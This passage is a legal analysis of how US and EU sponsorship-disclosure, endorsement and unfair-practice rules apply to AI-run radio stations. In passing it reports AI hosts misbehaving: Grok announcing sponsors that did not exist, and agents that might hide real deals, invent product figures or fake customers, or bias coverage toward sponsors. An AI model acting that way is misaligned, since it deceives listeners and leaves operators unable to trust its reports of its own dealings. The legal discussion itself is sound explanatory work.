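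The closest equivalent to an affidavit from an AI agent is an instruction in its prompt forbidding hidden payments, perhaps with a weekly request to list its sponsors. Neither gives much assurance alone. Grok announced sponsors that did not exist, and a model that invents deals could also omit real ones. A careful owner would have a person check each incoming payment against the agent's emails and the broadcast log, and would send every sponsor a short form asking what it had paid and what it expected in return. The form falls well within the duty of inquiry. Checking the payments is good practice, but after the 2022 decision the FCC might not be able to require it under section 317(c).

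### Two models of diligence

In July 2026, iHeartMedia agreed to do more than the statute requires. The FCC had opened an investigation after a January 2025 letter from Senator Marsha Blackburn, who alleged that stations were offering artists more airplay in return for playing free shows and hinting at less if they declined. iHeart denied this and told the FCC that artists played its festivals for the publicity, much as a film studio releases a trailer, and that airplay was "simply not part of the equation". The FCC sent two rounds of formal questions.

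The order that ended the investigation contains no fine. iHeart accepted the order's account of the underlying facts but admitted no liability. Without material new evidence, the FCC will not use the matter to question iHeart's fitness to hold licences. In return, the company took on these duties, most of them for three years:

- It must appoint a compliance officer, a contact in each market where it has a music station, and a hotline for employees. The officer has to certify compliance to the FCC under penalty of perjury, or explain why that is not possible.
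- Staff who work on music programming or deal with artists and labels need yearly training, and have to certify in writing that they completed it.
- iHeart must tell every artist it invites to an event that performing will not affect airplay.
- It must report violations connected with its events within 15 days of discovering them.
- For its major festivals, and for events in ten named cities, three of its reports to the FCC have to list the artists it invited, whether they agreed, what they received, and how much airplay they got in the three months before and after.

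iHeart also agreed that diligence means "a high duty of care", more than collecting affidavits.

Much of this plan would do little at an AI-run station, because it covers employees and an AI agent is not an employee. Having a model sign a training certificate, for example, would not be useful. The comparison of airplay before and after an event would work just as well, because it relies on play counts rather than anyone's account of their motives. The station could make the same comparison around every payment or discount, and its software could probably do so daily. A rise in plays would give the owner a reason to look at the emails, but it would not prove a deal, since a song can become popular at the same time.

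The foreign-sponsor rules that have applied since June 2026 offer a less burdensome model. After losing in court in 2022, the FCC stopped requiring stations to search federal sources but still required them to question their customers. A station leasing out airtime can now either certify that it has made the inquiries and ask the customer for a certificate too, or ask the customer to search the federal lists for its own name and send a screenshot. The trade group sued again and lost in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission*, in which Judge Henderson (2025) wrote for the same court that stations "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers". A station that asks has met its obligation even if the customer lies or never replies.

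These rules cover paid issue advertisements and public-service announcements as well as longer leases, but not ordinary commercials or candidates' own advertisements. They would not apply to Gemini's $45 deal if Gemini read it as a commercial. They also apply to programmes that a US studio sends abroad under a section 325(c) permit, if a foreign governmental entity paid for them.

Standard questions and one-page forms suit software. An agent could send the form to every customer, follow up on missing answers and file the replies. The FCC could adapt this method for ordinary sponsors without going beyond the 2022 decision. The forms would be less effective than iHeart's airplay reports at catching a customer determined to lie. If the buyer also used an AI agent, that agent could complete the form, and the station might meet its duty of inquiry without a person on either side reading the questions.

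## Hidden ties and false product claims under US consumer law

Section 317 does not apply to Andon FM's stations, but section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive practices, does. A station can violate section 5 by hiding a payment. It can also violate it by making false claims about a product, even if every listener knows who paid. An AI agent that sells the airtime and writes the advertisements could do either.

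### Deception and evidence

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what people buy or do. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how it would affect a reasonable member of that group.

Suppose an agent tells listeners that a meal kit feeds four when it feeds two. Listeners have no reason to doubt the claim, and portion size matters to anyone buying dinner. The FTC would not need to prove actual injury, as ANA, the US advertisers' trade association, noted in a 2025 outline of the law on AI influencers. A false claim about the colour of the box, however, would hardly be material. The FTC (2016) applies the same test to advertisements that look like ordinary content, such as a paid plug in the middle of a host's chat.

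A claim can also be deceptive because the advertiser had no evidence for it. Under the FTC's policy on advertising substantiation, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm if the claim is wrong and the cost of checking it. A health claim usually needs scientific evidence, and an advertiser that mentions tests must have them.

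AI agents are likely to have trouble with this requirement because language models are good at producing plausible details. A meal-kit company might tell the agent that its boxes now use less packaging, and the agent might turn that into "cuts your kitchen waste by 40 percent". Even if a later measurement confirmed the figure, nobody had a basis for it when the claim aired.

A sponsor that lets a station's AI agent choose the wording of an ad risks liability for unsupported claims the agent adds. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, give a similar example with a human presenter. A company hires an influencer to review a body lotion, and the influencer says it cures eczema, which the company never suggested. In the FTC's view, the influencer is liable for the unsupported claim, and so is the company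 if it lacks evidence that the lotion works. The FTC also says the company should have given the influencer guidance and monitored the results.

### Who counts as an endorser

The Guides apply section 5 to advertising that relies on someone's opinion or experience. Since the 2023 revision, the endorser only has to "appear to be" an individual, group or institution. During the consultation, one commenter called the phrase ambiguous and suggested naming virtual influencers if they were the target. The FTC replied in the notice adopting the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), that it also meant the writers of fake reviews and entities that do not exist. An AI host can therefore be an endorser even though no person holds the opinion.

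Only some speakers in advertisements are endorsers. If an announcer whom the public knows only as a drug company's spokesperson praises its painkiller, the FTC treats the words as the company's own. A famous racing driver who praises a brand of tyres is an endorser, because viewers will assume that the driver believes the praise. The wording also matters. An actor who calls a fitness machine the best "that I have ever tried" is endorsing it, even when reading from a script, but an actor who only explains how the machine works and what it costs is not.

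Regular listeners know a station's AI host from the music and talk, much as they would know a human disc jockey, so the host's first-person praise for a product will usually be an endorsement. A second synthetic voice that only reads commercials is closer to the painkiller announcer, whose praise is not an endorsement. An operator could reduce the risk of its advertisements being treated as endorsements by having the second voice read them without using the word "I".

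The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and carry no penalties of their own. If a station departs from them, the FTC must still show that its conduct was unfair or deceptive under section 5, and the station can respond with evidence of how listeners understood the advertisement. But an operator would be unwise to ignore the Guides, because they describe how the FTC will assess the case.

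### Material connections and how to disclose them

A material connection must be disclosed if a "significant minority" of the audience does not expect it. Such connections include money, free or discounted products, family relationships and the possibility of a prize. A connection can be material even if the seller did not ask for praise in return.

The FTC can therefore act on some arrangements that the broadcasting rules probably don't cover, such as when a record label gives an AI agent an unconditional discount and the agent then praises the label's songs on air without being asked. The discount resembles an example in the Guides in which a manufacturer sends a woodworking influencer an expensive lathe in the hope of a mention, and the influencer has to disclose the gift. A discount for every customer is different because it creates no special tie. It is unclear whether playing a song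 without comment endorses it. The FTC treats a paid video-game streamer's visible enjoyment as an implied recommendation, but listeners hear a disc jockey play hundreds of songs and may read little into any one of them.

A model's praise for its own developer is harder to classify. The Guides require a robot manufacturer's employee who promotes its products in an online forum to disclose the job. Grok is not xAI's employee, but listeners might discount its praise of xAI if they knew that xAI had made it. Some will already know from the name Grok and Roll Radio, though a significant minority may not. xAI could reply that nobody at the company asked for the praise, so it is no more an advertisement than a satisfied customer's post. That argument would be much weaker if xAI had trained the model to recommend its products. The operator can easily avoid the question by having the host say who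 made the model whenever it praises the developer.

For a disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous", ordinary consumers must find it difficult to miss and easy to understand. On radio this has several practical consequences:

- A spoken endorsement needs a spoken disclosure, at a volume, speed and cadence that people can follow. Grok's garbled broadcasts would not have met that standard.
- Online, the disclosure must be unavoidable, so a list of sponsors on the station's web page or its X profile will not do.
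- The disclosure should come close to the praise. The FTC rejects a notice in a talk show's closing credits, and a radio audience comes and goes even more than a television audience does.
- The disclosure has to be in the language of the advertisement. Listeners persuaded Gemini to switch languages, so an operator cannot rely on a single recorded notice in English.

The disclosure does not have to state the amount paid, but it must convey the kind of tie. The FTC gives the example of a reviewer who mentions getting a 99-cent app free but leaves out a $50 payment. An agent would make the same mistake if it thanked a startup for a free trial but didn't mention the $45 the startup had paid it.

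An obvious commercial doesn't need a statement that someone paid for it. When a podcast host reads a commercial near the start of an episode, listeners expect that the host is being paid. But if listeners would take the words as the host's own opinion, the host has to hold that opinion, even if the payment is disclosed.

### The Pixel 4 advertisements

In October 2019 Google wanted radio hosts to promote its new Pixel 4 phone. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Google LLC and iHeartMedia, Inc*, Google paid iHeartMedia more than $2.6 million to record and broadcast the advertisements, and paid eleven smaller radio networks almost $2 million to do the same.

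Google supplied the scripts. In the English version, the host called the Pixel 4 "my favorite phone camera out there" and described photographing a son's football game, a meteor shower and a rare owl in the back yard. The Spanish version mentioned a daughter's school play. An iHeartMedia employee asked whether the hosts could adapt the details to their own lives, for example if they had children, and Google's media buyer agreed.

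Most of the hosts had never used the phone. Before the first recordings, iHeartMedia asked Google for phones and warned that it could not require hosts to say "I" about a product they had not physically used. Google replied that the phone was not in shops yet and that shipping would take more than a week and mean lost airtime, so iHeartMedia went ahead without it. When Google wanted a second round in early 2020, iHeartMedia asked again and raised the possibility of buying phones itself. A Google employee sent a link to a page about the phone's features. Google later provided five phones, one for each market, and 25 iHeartMedia hosts recorded advertisements in those markets.

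| Recorded | Stations | Hosts | Broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | iHeartMedia, ten markets | 43 | Over 11,200 |
| October 2019 | Other networks, ten markets | 54 | 10,900 |
| February 2020 | iHeartMedia, five markets | 25 | Over 3,975 |
| February 2020 | Other networks, five markets | 16 | Over 2,200 |

These figures add up to at least 28,275 broadcasts, and the FTC put the total at nearly 29,000. It charged both companies with falsely representing that iHeartMedia's hosts owned or regularly used the phone and had taken pictures with it at night. It charged only Google over the hosts at other networks. Neither charge concerned a hidden payment. Listeners who knew that Google was paying could still have believed that the hosts had used the phone.

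The companies settled, and the FTC made the orders final in February 2023. They paid the FTC nothing but paid $9.4 million in penalties under separate settlements with seven states. MediaPost's *Google, iHeartMedia Sued By FTC And States Over Fake Endorsements* reported that the Texas settlement covered only iHeartMedia because Texas was suing Google separately.

The FTC's *Agreement with Respondent iHeartMedia, Inc. Containing Consent Order* bars iHeartMedia from misrepresenting that an endorser has owned or used any consumer product or service, or misrepresenting the endorser's experience with it. iHeartMedia neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Google's order has a similar ban for certain products. For ten years, iHeartMedia must file annual compliance reports and create records of its endorsements, including who the endorser was, what the endorser received, whether that included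 the product, and a copy of each different endorsement. The order lasts at least 20 years.

### An AI host that loves coffee

Suppose an AI host reads a coffee company's advertisement and says "I love this coffee." If listeners think the host is a person, the line is almost certainly deceptive, because the host has never tasted the coffee. In a closely similar example in the Guides, a well-known disc jockey talks in a radio advertisement about enjoying making coffee with a particular machine. Listeners will assume the disc jockey uses the machine regularly, so the advertisement is deceptive if the disc jockey has used it only at a manufacturer's demonstration.

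It is less clear what happens if the host has just announced that it is an AI. The Guides have no example of this.

One reading is that "I love this coffee" still implies that the host has drunk it, because that is what the words ordinarily mean. Someone who tunes in halfway through may also hear the praise without the disclosure. A disclosure also fails if the rest of the advertisement contradicts it, as when a host calls itself software and then talks about its morning cup. The FTC has reason to be sceptical of disclaimers, because when it tested "Results not typical" and a stronger version in advertisements with testimonials, neither did enough to stop people from believing that the results were typical. Listeners who understand that the host cannot taste may still infer that it compared several coffees and picked this one, when it was only paid to read a script.

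On the other reading, no reasonable listener thinks that software drinks coffee. The Guides do not treat an obviously fictional conversation between two shoppers about detergent as an endorsement, and they let advertisers use actors in place of real customers if the advertisement clearly says so. An AI voice that identifies itself as AI could be treated the same way. Its "love" for the coffee would then be only the advertiser's enthusiasm, which nobody can check and few people rely on. The company would still need evidence for any factual claim, such as that it roasts the beans the day it ships them.

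The second reading seems better for the bare line, as long as the disclosure comes right beside it. The first reading becomes stronger as the host adds details, such as two cups before the breakfast show or a favourite mug. Like the owl in the Pixel script, these details serve only to make the experience sound real.

Disclosing that the host is an AI helps much less if an AI can use the product. If Gemini told listeners that the startup's scheduling app had made its week easier, they could reasonably believe it, since Gemini did have a schedule to manage. Knowing that the host was software would make the claim more plausible. If Gemini had never opened the app, the situation would closely resemble the Pixel 4 case.

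### The rule on fake testimonials

The FTC also has a binding rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, 16 CFR 465, which took effect in October 2024. Among other things, it bars businesses from writing, creating or selling a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, used the product, or had the experience described. The rule covers testimonials from ordinary consumers and well-known people. Knowing violations can lead to civil penalties.

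A spoken line can be a testimonial even if it never appears on a review site, but it must be an advertising or promotional message that people are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone who has bought, used or otherwise had experience with the product. "I love this coffee", from a host that listeners take for a person, probably qualifies. The station is a business, its agent wrote the line, and the person who supposedly drank the coffee does not exist. The operator could object that listeners hear a presenter doing a job rather than a customer describing a purchase. That objection might work for a flat reading of the coffee company's slogan, but not for a story about the host drinking the coffee at breakfast.

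If the host has clearly identified itself as an AI, the answer depends on the same two readings. Listeners who do not think anyone drank the coffee have not heard a testimonial as the rule defines it.

Inventing a customer is a clearer violation. An agent might liven up a script by adding that Maria from Fresno has slept better since she switched to decaf. If Maria does not exist, telling listeners that the host is an AI does not correct the false claim about her. The rule's provision on disseminating testimonials covers only those about a business's own products or services, so it would not cover a station that merely airs another company's finished advertisement with a fake customer in it. Section 5 could still apply to the station.

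### The FTC's approach to AI since 2025

In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews. The case was part of a campaign called Operation AI Comply, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. To settle, Rytr accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials, and the FTC approved the final order that December. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented.

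The FTC set that order aside on 22 December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint had not described a violation. The FTC listed three recognised situations in which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive: it supplies deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. Rytr fitted none of them, since its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with it. The FTC also found that the complaint did not adequately allege substantial harm to consumers, and it cited the White House's AI Action Plan,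 under which it had to review orders that burden AI innovation.

The decision helps companies that sell general-purpose models and speech software, but it helps an AI-run station much less, because the station broadcasts the claim itself. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep holding accountable those who use AI to deceive. The August 2026 orders against Cox Media Group, over an AI service that did not exist, suggest that the FTC intended to keep that promise.

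A month earlier, in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC had proposed that an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its system's output away from what they reasonably expect. The FTC was mainly concerned with undisclosed ideological aims and with state laws that it believes encourage them. A company might avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but not in the fine print, as Inside Privacy explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a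 final version.

The proposal's reasoning could extend to a developer that secretly trained its model to favour its own products, since users of a supposedly neutral assistant would not expect that. It applies less clearly to radio, because listeners never chose the model or saw the developer's promises about it, and many expect a commercial station to be selling something.

Ferguson was more direct about agents in September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he described an AI agent as a tool and criticised companies for using human-sounding language about agents to escape responsibility for what the agents do. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". In the Pixel 4 case, the emails about the missing phones showed that both companies knew most of the hosts had not used the product. If an operator told its agent to "sound like you drink it every morning", the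 prompt log could likewise show that the operator knew the agent had not used the product.

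## Recognisable advertising under European law

American broadcasting law concentrates on who paid, whereas EU laws, though their wording varies, share the principle that audiences must be able to recognise a commercial communication as such. Naming the payer often makes advertising recognisable, and a few of the rules require it. Under others, a station can set its advertising apart, for example with a jingle and the word "advertisement", without saying who ordered it.

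### Advertising, sponsorship and product placement on video

The most detailed rules are in the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which does not cover radio. The current consolidated text, which includes amendments made since 2010, dates from February 2025. Article 9 requires commercial communications to be readily recognisable and prohibits surreptitious ones.

*Appendix 2*, a set of extracts from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives an older version of the definition, which covers images that promote a business "in return for payment or for similar consideration or for self-promotional purposes". The self-promotion clause would matter to a European company that, like Andon Labs, had both stations and an AI-managed café. If the company's animated host recommended its café, the recommendation would be a commercial communication even though nobody had paid for it.

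Advertising is surreptitious if a programme shows or mentions a product, the media provider intends this as advertising, and the public might not realise it. Payment is enough to establish the intention. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the intention can exist without payment, in a case about a Greek television programme in which the presenter and a dentist discussed a cosmetic treatment. Without payment, a regulator would need other evidence of the provider's intention, which is difficult to find if an AI agent alone decided to mention the product.

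Lawful commercial communications come mainly in three forms:

| Form | What it is | What viewers must be able to tell | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | An announcement promoting goods or services for payment, or promoting the broadcaster's own | That it is advertising, because sound, pictures or position set it apart from programmes | Isolated spots are an exception, except during sport |
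| Sponsorship | A contribution to the cost of a programme or service, meant to promote the contributor | That there is a sponsor, and who it is, from a name, logo or other symbol | No harm to editorial independence; no direct encouragement to buy; no sponsored news or current affairs |
| Product placement | A product or brand that appears in a programme for payment | That the programme contains product placement, at its start and end and after each advertising break | The first two limits on sponsorship; no undue prominence; none in news, current affairs, consumer, religious or children's programmes |

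On a live video channel in the EU, a single advertisement between two songs would be an isolated spot. The agent would normally have to group it with other advertisements, but Gemini had only one paying sponsor, so it would have had no others to group it with.

Editorial independence is the hardest sponsorship condition for an AI-run station to meet. At a television company, the sales department can keep a sponsor's wishes away from the editors. An AI agent that has just negotiated with a sponsor may still have the emails in its context when it picks the next topic, and it might skip a story about a recall of the sponsor's product even if nobody asked it to. An operator could have one agent sell sponsorship and another, without access to the sales correspondence, choose the programmes. Separate software could then insert the sponsor's name, so the second agent never needs to know it.

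### Hidden intent and paid editorial content in any medium

Two provisions of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deal with disguised advertising, and they require different proof.

Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads consumers by failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice, unless the context makes it apparent. The omission must also be likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice reads that term broadly, and held in 2013 that it includes the decision to enter a shop. A listener who visits a café because a host praised it has therefore taken a transactional decision, even if she leaves without ordering.

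Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, whether or not they are likely to affect consumers' decisions. Point 11 covers the use of editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and neither the content nor any clearly identifiable "images or sounds" reveal this. A spoken statement on the radio can therefore be enough to comply.

The directive does not define editorial content. Luzak and Goanta (2022), in *#Paidpartnership Means More than Money*, describe it as mass communication that mixes facts with the author's opinion, is not explicitly aimed at selling, and remains the editor's responsibility. They argue that influencers' posts can qualify if the influencers keep control over them. An AI host's chat between songs fits most of this description, though it is again unclear whether an AI-run station has an editor. If the sponsor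 dictated every word, the chat would look less like editorial content, and a regulator would do better to rely on Article 7(2).

Both provisions apply to traders, and a media company is not always acting as a trader when it publishes someone else's promotion. In another 2013 case, a German newspaper publisher had marked paid articles "sponsored by", although state press law required the German word for advertisement. The Court held that the directive did not cover the publisher's conduct because the publisher was not promoting its own product. It also held that the state could still enforce its press law. A station's operator could try the same argument.

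The argument has two weaknesses. First, the directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. Second, the European Commission issued guidance in 2021, which Luzak and Goanta quote, treating influencers who frequently promote things to consumers as traders, however small their following. An agent that finds the sponsor, writes the plug and delivers it as the host's own opinion looks more like an influencer than a newspaper publisher. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, brands that commission or benefit from an influencer's advertising can also be liable, even without editorial control over it.

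### Peek & Cloppenburg and the meaning of payment

The Court of Justice had to decide what counts as payment under point 11 in a dispute between two German clothing retailers, both called Peek & Cloppenburg. The companies are independent and have divided the German market between them. In March 2011 the fashion magazine *Grazia* ran a two-page article inviting readers to a shopping evening at the Düsseldorf company's shops. The article included pictures of the shops and clothes. The Hamburg company sued, arguing that readers could not clearly recognise the article as advertising.

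The Danish text of the ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Domstolens dom (Sjette Afdeling)* (2021), records that the Düsseldorf company did not pay the magazine's publisher any money for the article. The company and the publisher organised the event together and shared its costs. The company also provided its shops and staff, and let the magazine use the pictures free of charge. The article specified which of the two retailers was behind the announcement, but the referring German court did not think this made the connection between the promotion, the payment and the retailer clear enough.

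The wording of point 11 did not settle whether free pictures counted as payment. The English "paid for" and the German "bezahlt" suggest money, while the French and Italian versions refer more broadly to financing the promotion or bearing its costs. The Court chose the broader meaning because point 11 is meant to protect consumers from hidden advertising and preserve their trust in the neutrality of the press, which favours can undermine as easily as cash.

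Under the Court's test, a trader has paid if it provided "consideration with an asset value" and there is a definite link between that benefit and the publication. Free use of copyright-protected pictures of the retailer's shops and products met the test. The Court also confirmed that an advertiser's competitors can challenge such a practice in national courts.

Section 317 of the US Communications Act is about as broad as European law. The main difference is that US law exempts what a supplier provides for use in the programme, if the supplier gets no more than a reasonable mention. If a television station had broadcast the *Grazia* article, it would probably have failed that condition, because it invited the audience to a shopping evening, which was not necessary for showing pictures of clothes.

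The two tests could give different results for a plainer item. Suppose a clothing chain lends a television station pictures for a feature on winter coats, and the presenter only mentions which coats are the chain's. In the United States, the station would probably not have to announce anything. In the EU, the pictures arguably count as payment if the feature promotes the coats, because they have a value and the chain supplied them for the feature. Under a literal reading of the European test, every free record could also count as payment once a presenter praises the song. A court might avoid that result by finding no definite link when the label sends the same record to every station and asks for nothing in return.

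The Commission's guidance goes further than the Court did. Under the guidance, an influencer's endorsement has a commercial element if the influencer received any form of consideration, including discounts, trips and unsolicited gifts. Luzak and Goanta question whether the influencer owes any advertising in return if the brand sees its parcel as a mere gift. Cases involving unsolicited gifts may therefore be easier to pursue under Article 7(2) than under point 11, which requires proof of the link. The FTC's idea of a material connection also covers such gifts.

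### Podcasts and online platforms

Article 6 of the e-Commerce Directive is the European rule closest to American sponsorship identification. People must be able to recognise a commercial communication in an online service and identify on whose behalf it is made. If it offers a discount or gift, the conditions must be easy to find. The rule covers podcasts but probably not live streams. The definition of commercial communication excludes information compiled independently of the business concerned, particularly without payment, so an agent could recommend a café on its own initiative without triggering Article 6.

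Article 26 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms such as YouTube. When a platform shows an advertisement, users must be able to see that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main criteria for choosing who sees it. These requirements cover a commercial that the platform inserts before a station's video. A plug inside the video falls outside this part of Article 26 because the sponsor paid the station, not the platform.

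For such plugs, the law firm Freshfields notes, platforms must give users a tool to declare that their content is commercial. Once a user does so, the platform must label the content. If a station streams on a platform around the clock and its operator turns the label on once for the whole stream, viewers learn that the stream contains advertising, but not which remarks someone paid for. Letting the agent control the label would be more useful, though the operator would then depend on the agent to report its own deals.

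A station that streams only its own programmes from its own website is not an online platform, so Article 26 does not apply to the site.

### How Germany treats radio

Germany applies most of the video rules to radio through the Interstate Media Treaty. Advertising must be easy to recognise and distinguishable from editorial content, and on radio a sound such as a jingle must separate the two. Advertisers may not influence the rest of the programme. A sponsored programme must identify its sponsor briefly at the beginning or end, and nobody may sponsor the news.

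The treaty also prohibits surreptitious advertising on radio, in much the same terms as the directive uses for video. Product placement is lawful except in news, political, consumer, religious and children's programmes. A radio station cannot show a caption, so it has to give listeners an equivalent notice.

Paying for a programme to cover a particular subject, which the treaty calls topic placement, is unlawful even if the payment is disclosed. An AI developer could not, for example, legally pay a German station to run cheerful items about AI in the workplace. In the United States, a station could generally accept the money as long as it announced the sponsor.

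For podcasts, the treaty has a shorter rule, which requires clearly recognisable advertising and a clear separation between it and the other content.

The German Act against Unfair Competition implements the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Since 2022, it has presumed that anyone who promotes someone else's business received or was promised something in return, unless the promoter can make the contrary credible. If there was nothing in return, the promotion has no commercial purpose. The presumption is awkward for AI-run stations. If a German station's host kept praising a brand of headphones for no apparent reason, the operator would have to show that nobody had paid. The agent's own assurance would not be very convincing, because Grok invented deals. A complete set of emails and bank records would be stronger evidence.

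### A mention in return for vouchers

Suppose a company in Leipzig runs a web station whose AI agent emails a nearby café. The café sends ten vouchers worth €10 each, and in return the agent promises to mention the café on its morning show for a week. The company's staff use the vouchers for their own breakfasts. Between two songs, the AI host tells listeners that the café has the best cinnamon rolls in the city and that they should go before eleven, but does not mention the vouchers.

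**On a live audio stream**, this is surreptitious advertising under the media treaty. The vouchers are a form of consideration, so the law treats the mention as intended for advertising, and listeners have no way of knowing about the deal. A placement notice alone would not make the script lawful, because product placement may not directly encourage people to buy, and telling them to go before eleven does that. The agent could do one of two things:

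- It could turn the plug into a commercial, with a jingle before it and another before the music resumes. The host could then urge people to go to the café as much as it liked, provided that what it said about the rolls was not misleading.
- It could leave the mention in the conversation, tell listeners that the café had paid for it with vouchers, and drop both the urging and most of the praise.

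The original script also breaks consumer law. The vouchers have an asset value, the emails show the link, and the host's chat is probably editorial content, so point 11 applies. A rival café could sue without proving that the mention led anyone to buy a cinnamon roll. If the company later put the show online as a podcast, Article 6 of the e-Commerce Directive would require it to identify the café as the business behind the promotion.

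**On video**, the same script is unlawful for the same reasons but harder to correct. Suppose the company gives the host an animated face, streams the show on a video platform and has editorial responsibility, and the channel meets the directive's other conditions. A placement notice must then appear at the start and end of the programme and after any advertising break. If the agent accepts the vouchers at 9:20, it cannot announce them at the start of a programme that began at 9:00, so it would have to save the mention for the next one. A stream that runs all day without a break has no obvious start or end, so the company would need to divide it into programmes.

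Turning the plug into a commercial creates a problem if the agent has no other advertisements to run with it, because the commercial would then be an isolated spot. The company should also declare the promotion with the platform's tool.

The media rules are more lenient if the agent gives the vouchers away as prizes in a quiz. Free prizes and props from a company count as product placement only if they have significant value. Guidelines from Germany's media regulators have put the threshold at 1 percent of a programme's production costs and at least €1,000, far more than these vouchers are worth. The host could name the café as the donor without a placement notice, although lavish praise might still be surreptitious advertising. Point 11 has no value threshold, so consumer law might require the station to disclose the gift even when media law does not. The easiest solution is for the host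 to say, as quiz hosts usually do, that the café donated the prizes.

### The pending reforms

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the substance of the directive carries over, including the list in Annex I, so the Court's reading of "paid" should remain relevant. The regulation would apply directly and replace 27 sets of national rules. The German presumption of payment might not survive, because it appears in national law and not in the directive.

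The proposal also has an article on influencer marketing, which *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes in detail. Influencers would have to disclose their commercial intent in each communication, using the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". On online platforms, they would have to use the declaration tool that the Digital Services Act now only requires platforms to offer. Businesses that hire influencers would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers comply. A breach would automatically count as an unfair practice.

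If these rules covered the station in Leipzig, the host would have to use one of the two terms every time it mentioned the café. A host that named a paying listener 131 times, as Grok did, would need 131 disclosures. The café would have to write this duty into its deal with the agent or otherwise make sure the host complied.

It is uncertain whether they would cover an AI host. The proposal defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products in exchange for payment. The trader in Leipzig is the company, but listeners know the host and may never have heard of the company. The company could argue that it has no popularity of its own. A court would probably reject that argument, because the company created the host and earns money from its appeal, but adding a few words on synthetic presenters to the proposal would settle the question more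 cheaply than a lawsuit. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover radio. The quoted wording is not limited to social media, but the Commission's explanation of the proposal refers to "marketing by social media influencers".

In their first assessment of the proposal, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open whether it would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation enters into force, so they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

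The review of the audiovisual directive is at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 a Commission vice-president announced a delay until the first quarter of 2027, as Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026) reported. If the Commission follows the European Media Board's advice to include radio and podcasts to a limited extent, sound-only stations could come under EU media rules on advertising for the first time. This would change little for the station in Leipzig, because German law already imposes similar duties on radio, but it would matter more to stations in countries with lighter radio rules.

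## Sponsors that do not exist

Rules on paid speech mostly deal with payments that a station fails to disclose. When Grok credited "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" on air, it announced payments that nobody had made. Aspiring influencers had done something similar. In 2018 Taylor Lorenz reported in *The Atlantic* that they were labelling unpaid posts as sponsored, partly in the hope that real brands would want to hire them. Whatever led Grok to invent its sponsors, its claim could likewise make a company want to advertise on its station.

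### Why the payment rules do not apply

Suppose a licensed FM station had broadcast Grok's claim about xAI. Section 317 would require a sponsorship announcement only if the facts met these conditions in turn:

1. Someone has paid or promised the station something of value, or received a bill from it. xAI had done none of these.
2. The payment was for something the station broadcast. Without a payment, nothing on the station was paid matter, including the remark about xAI.
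3. The paid matter went on air. Only then must the station name the real payer.

Section 317 does not separately forbid a station to announce a sponsor it doesn't have. The reporting duty in section 508 also depends on a payment, so it doesn't apply to a sponsor that doesn't exist.

If the agent invented a deal and then sent xAI an invoice, the station would literally have "charged" for the mention. But the FCC would be unlikely to insist on a sponsorship credit for a company that had never agreed to sponsor anything, since the credit would only repeat the falsehood.

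The listener did pay Grok a dollar. If it was for the mention, section 317 would require a licensed station to name the listener, and Grok did so 131 times. The statute doesn't require a station to disclose how much a sponsor paid, so exaggerating the amount would not violate it.

The European ban on undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content also applies only if there was a payment. German law presumes payment, so if a German station credited a real crypto company that had paid nothing, the operator would have to make it credible that its own station's announcement was false.

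### Hoaxes, distorted news and a licensee's general duties

The FCC has other policies on false broadcasts, but they fit invented sponsors poorly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Broadcast hoaxes* (2024) forbids a licensee from broadcasting false information about "a crime or a catastrophe" if the licensee knows it is false, substantial public harm is foreseeable, and the broadcast directly causes such harm. FindLaw's *Broadcast hoaxes* defines this harm as beginning immediately and damaging property, endangering health or safety, or diverting the police or similar services from their work. A false sponsorship credit is about neither a crime nor a catastrophe, though an agent that falsely announced the theft of a crypto sponsor's deposits would come closer to breaking the rule.

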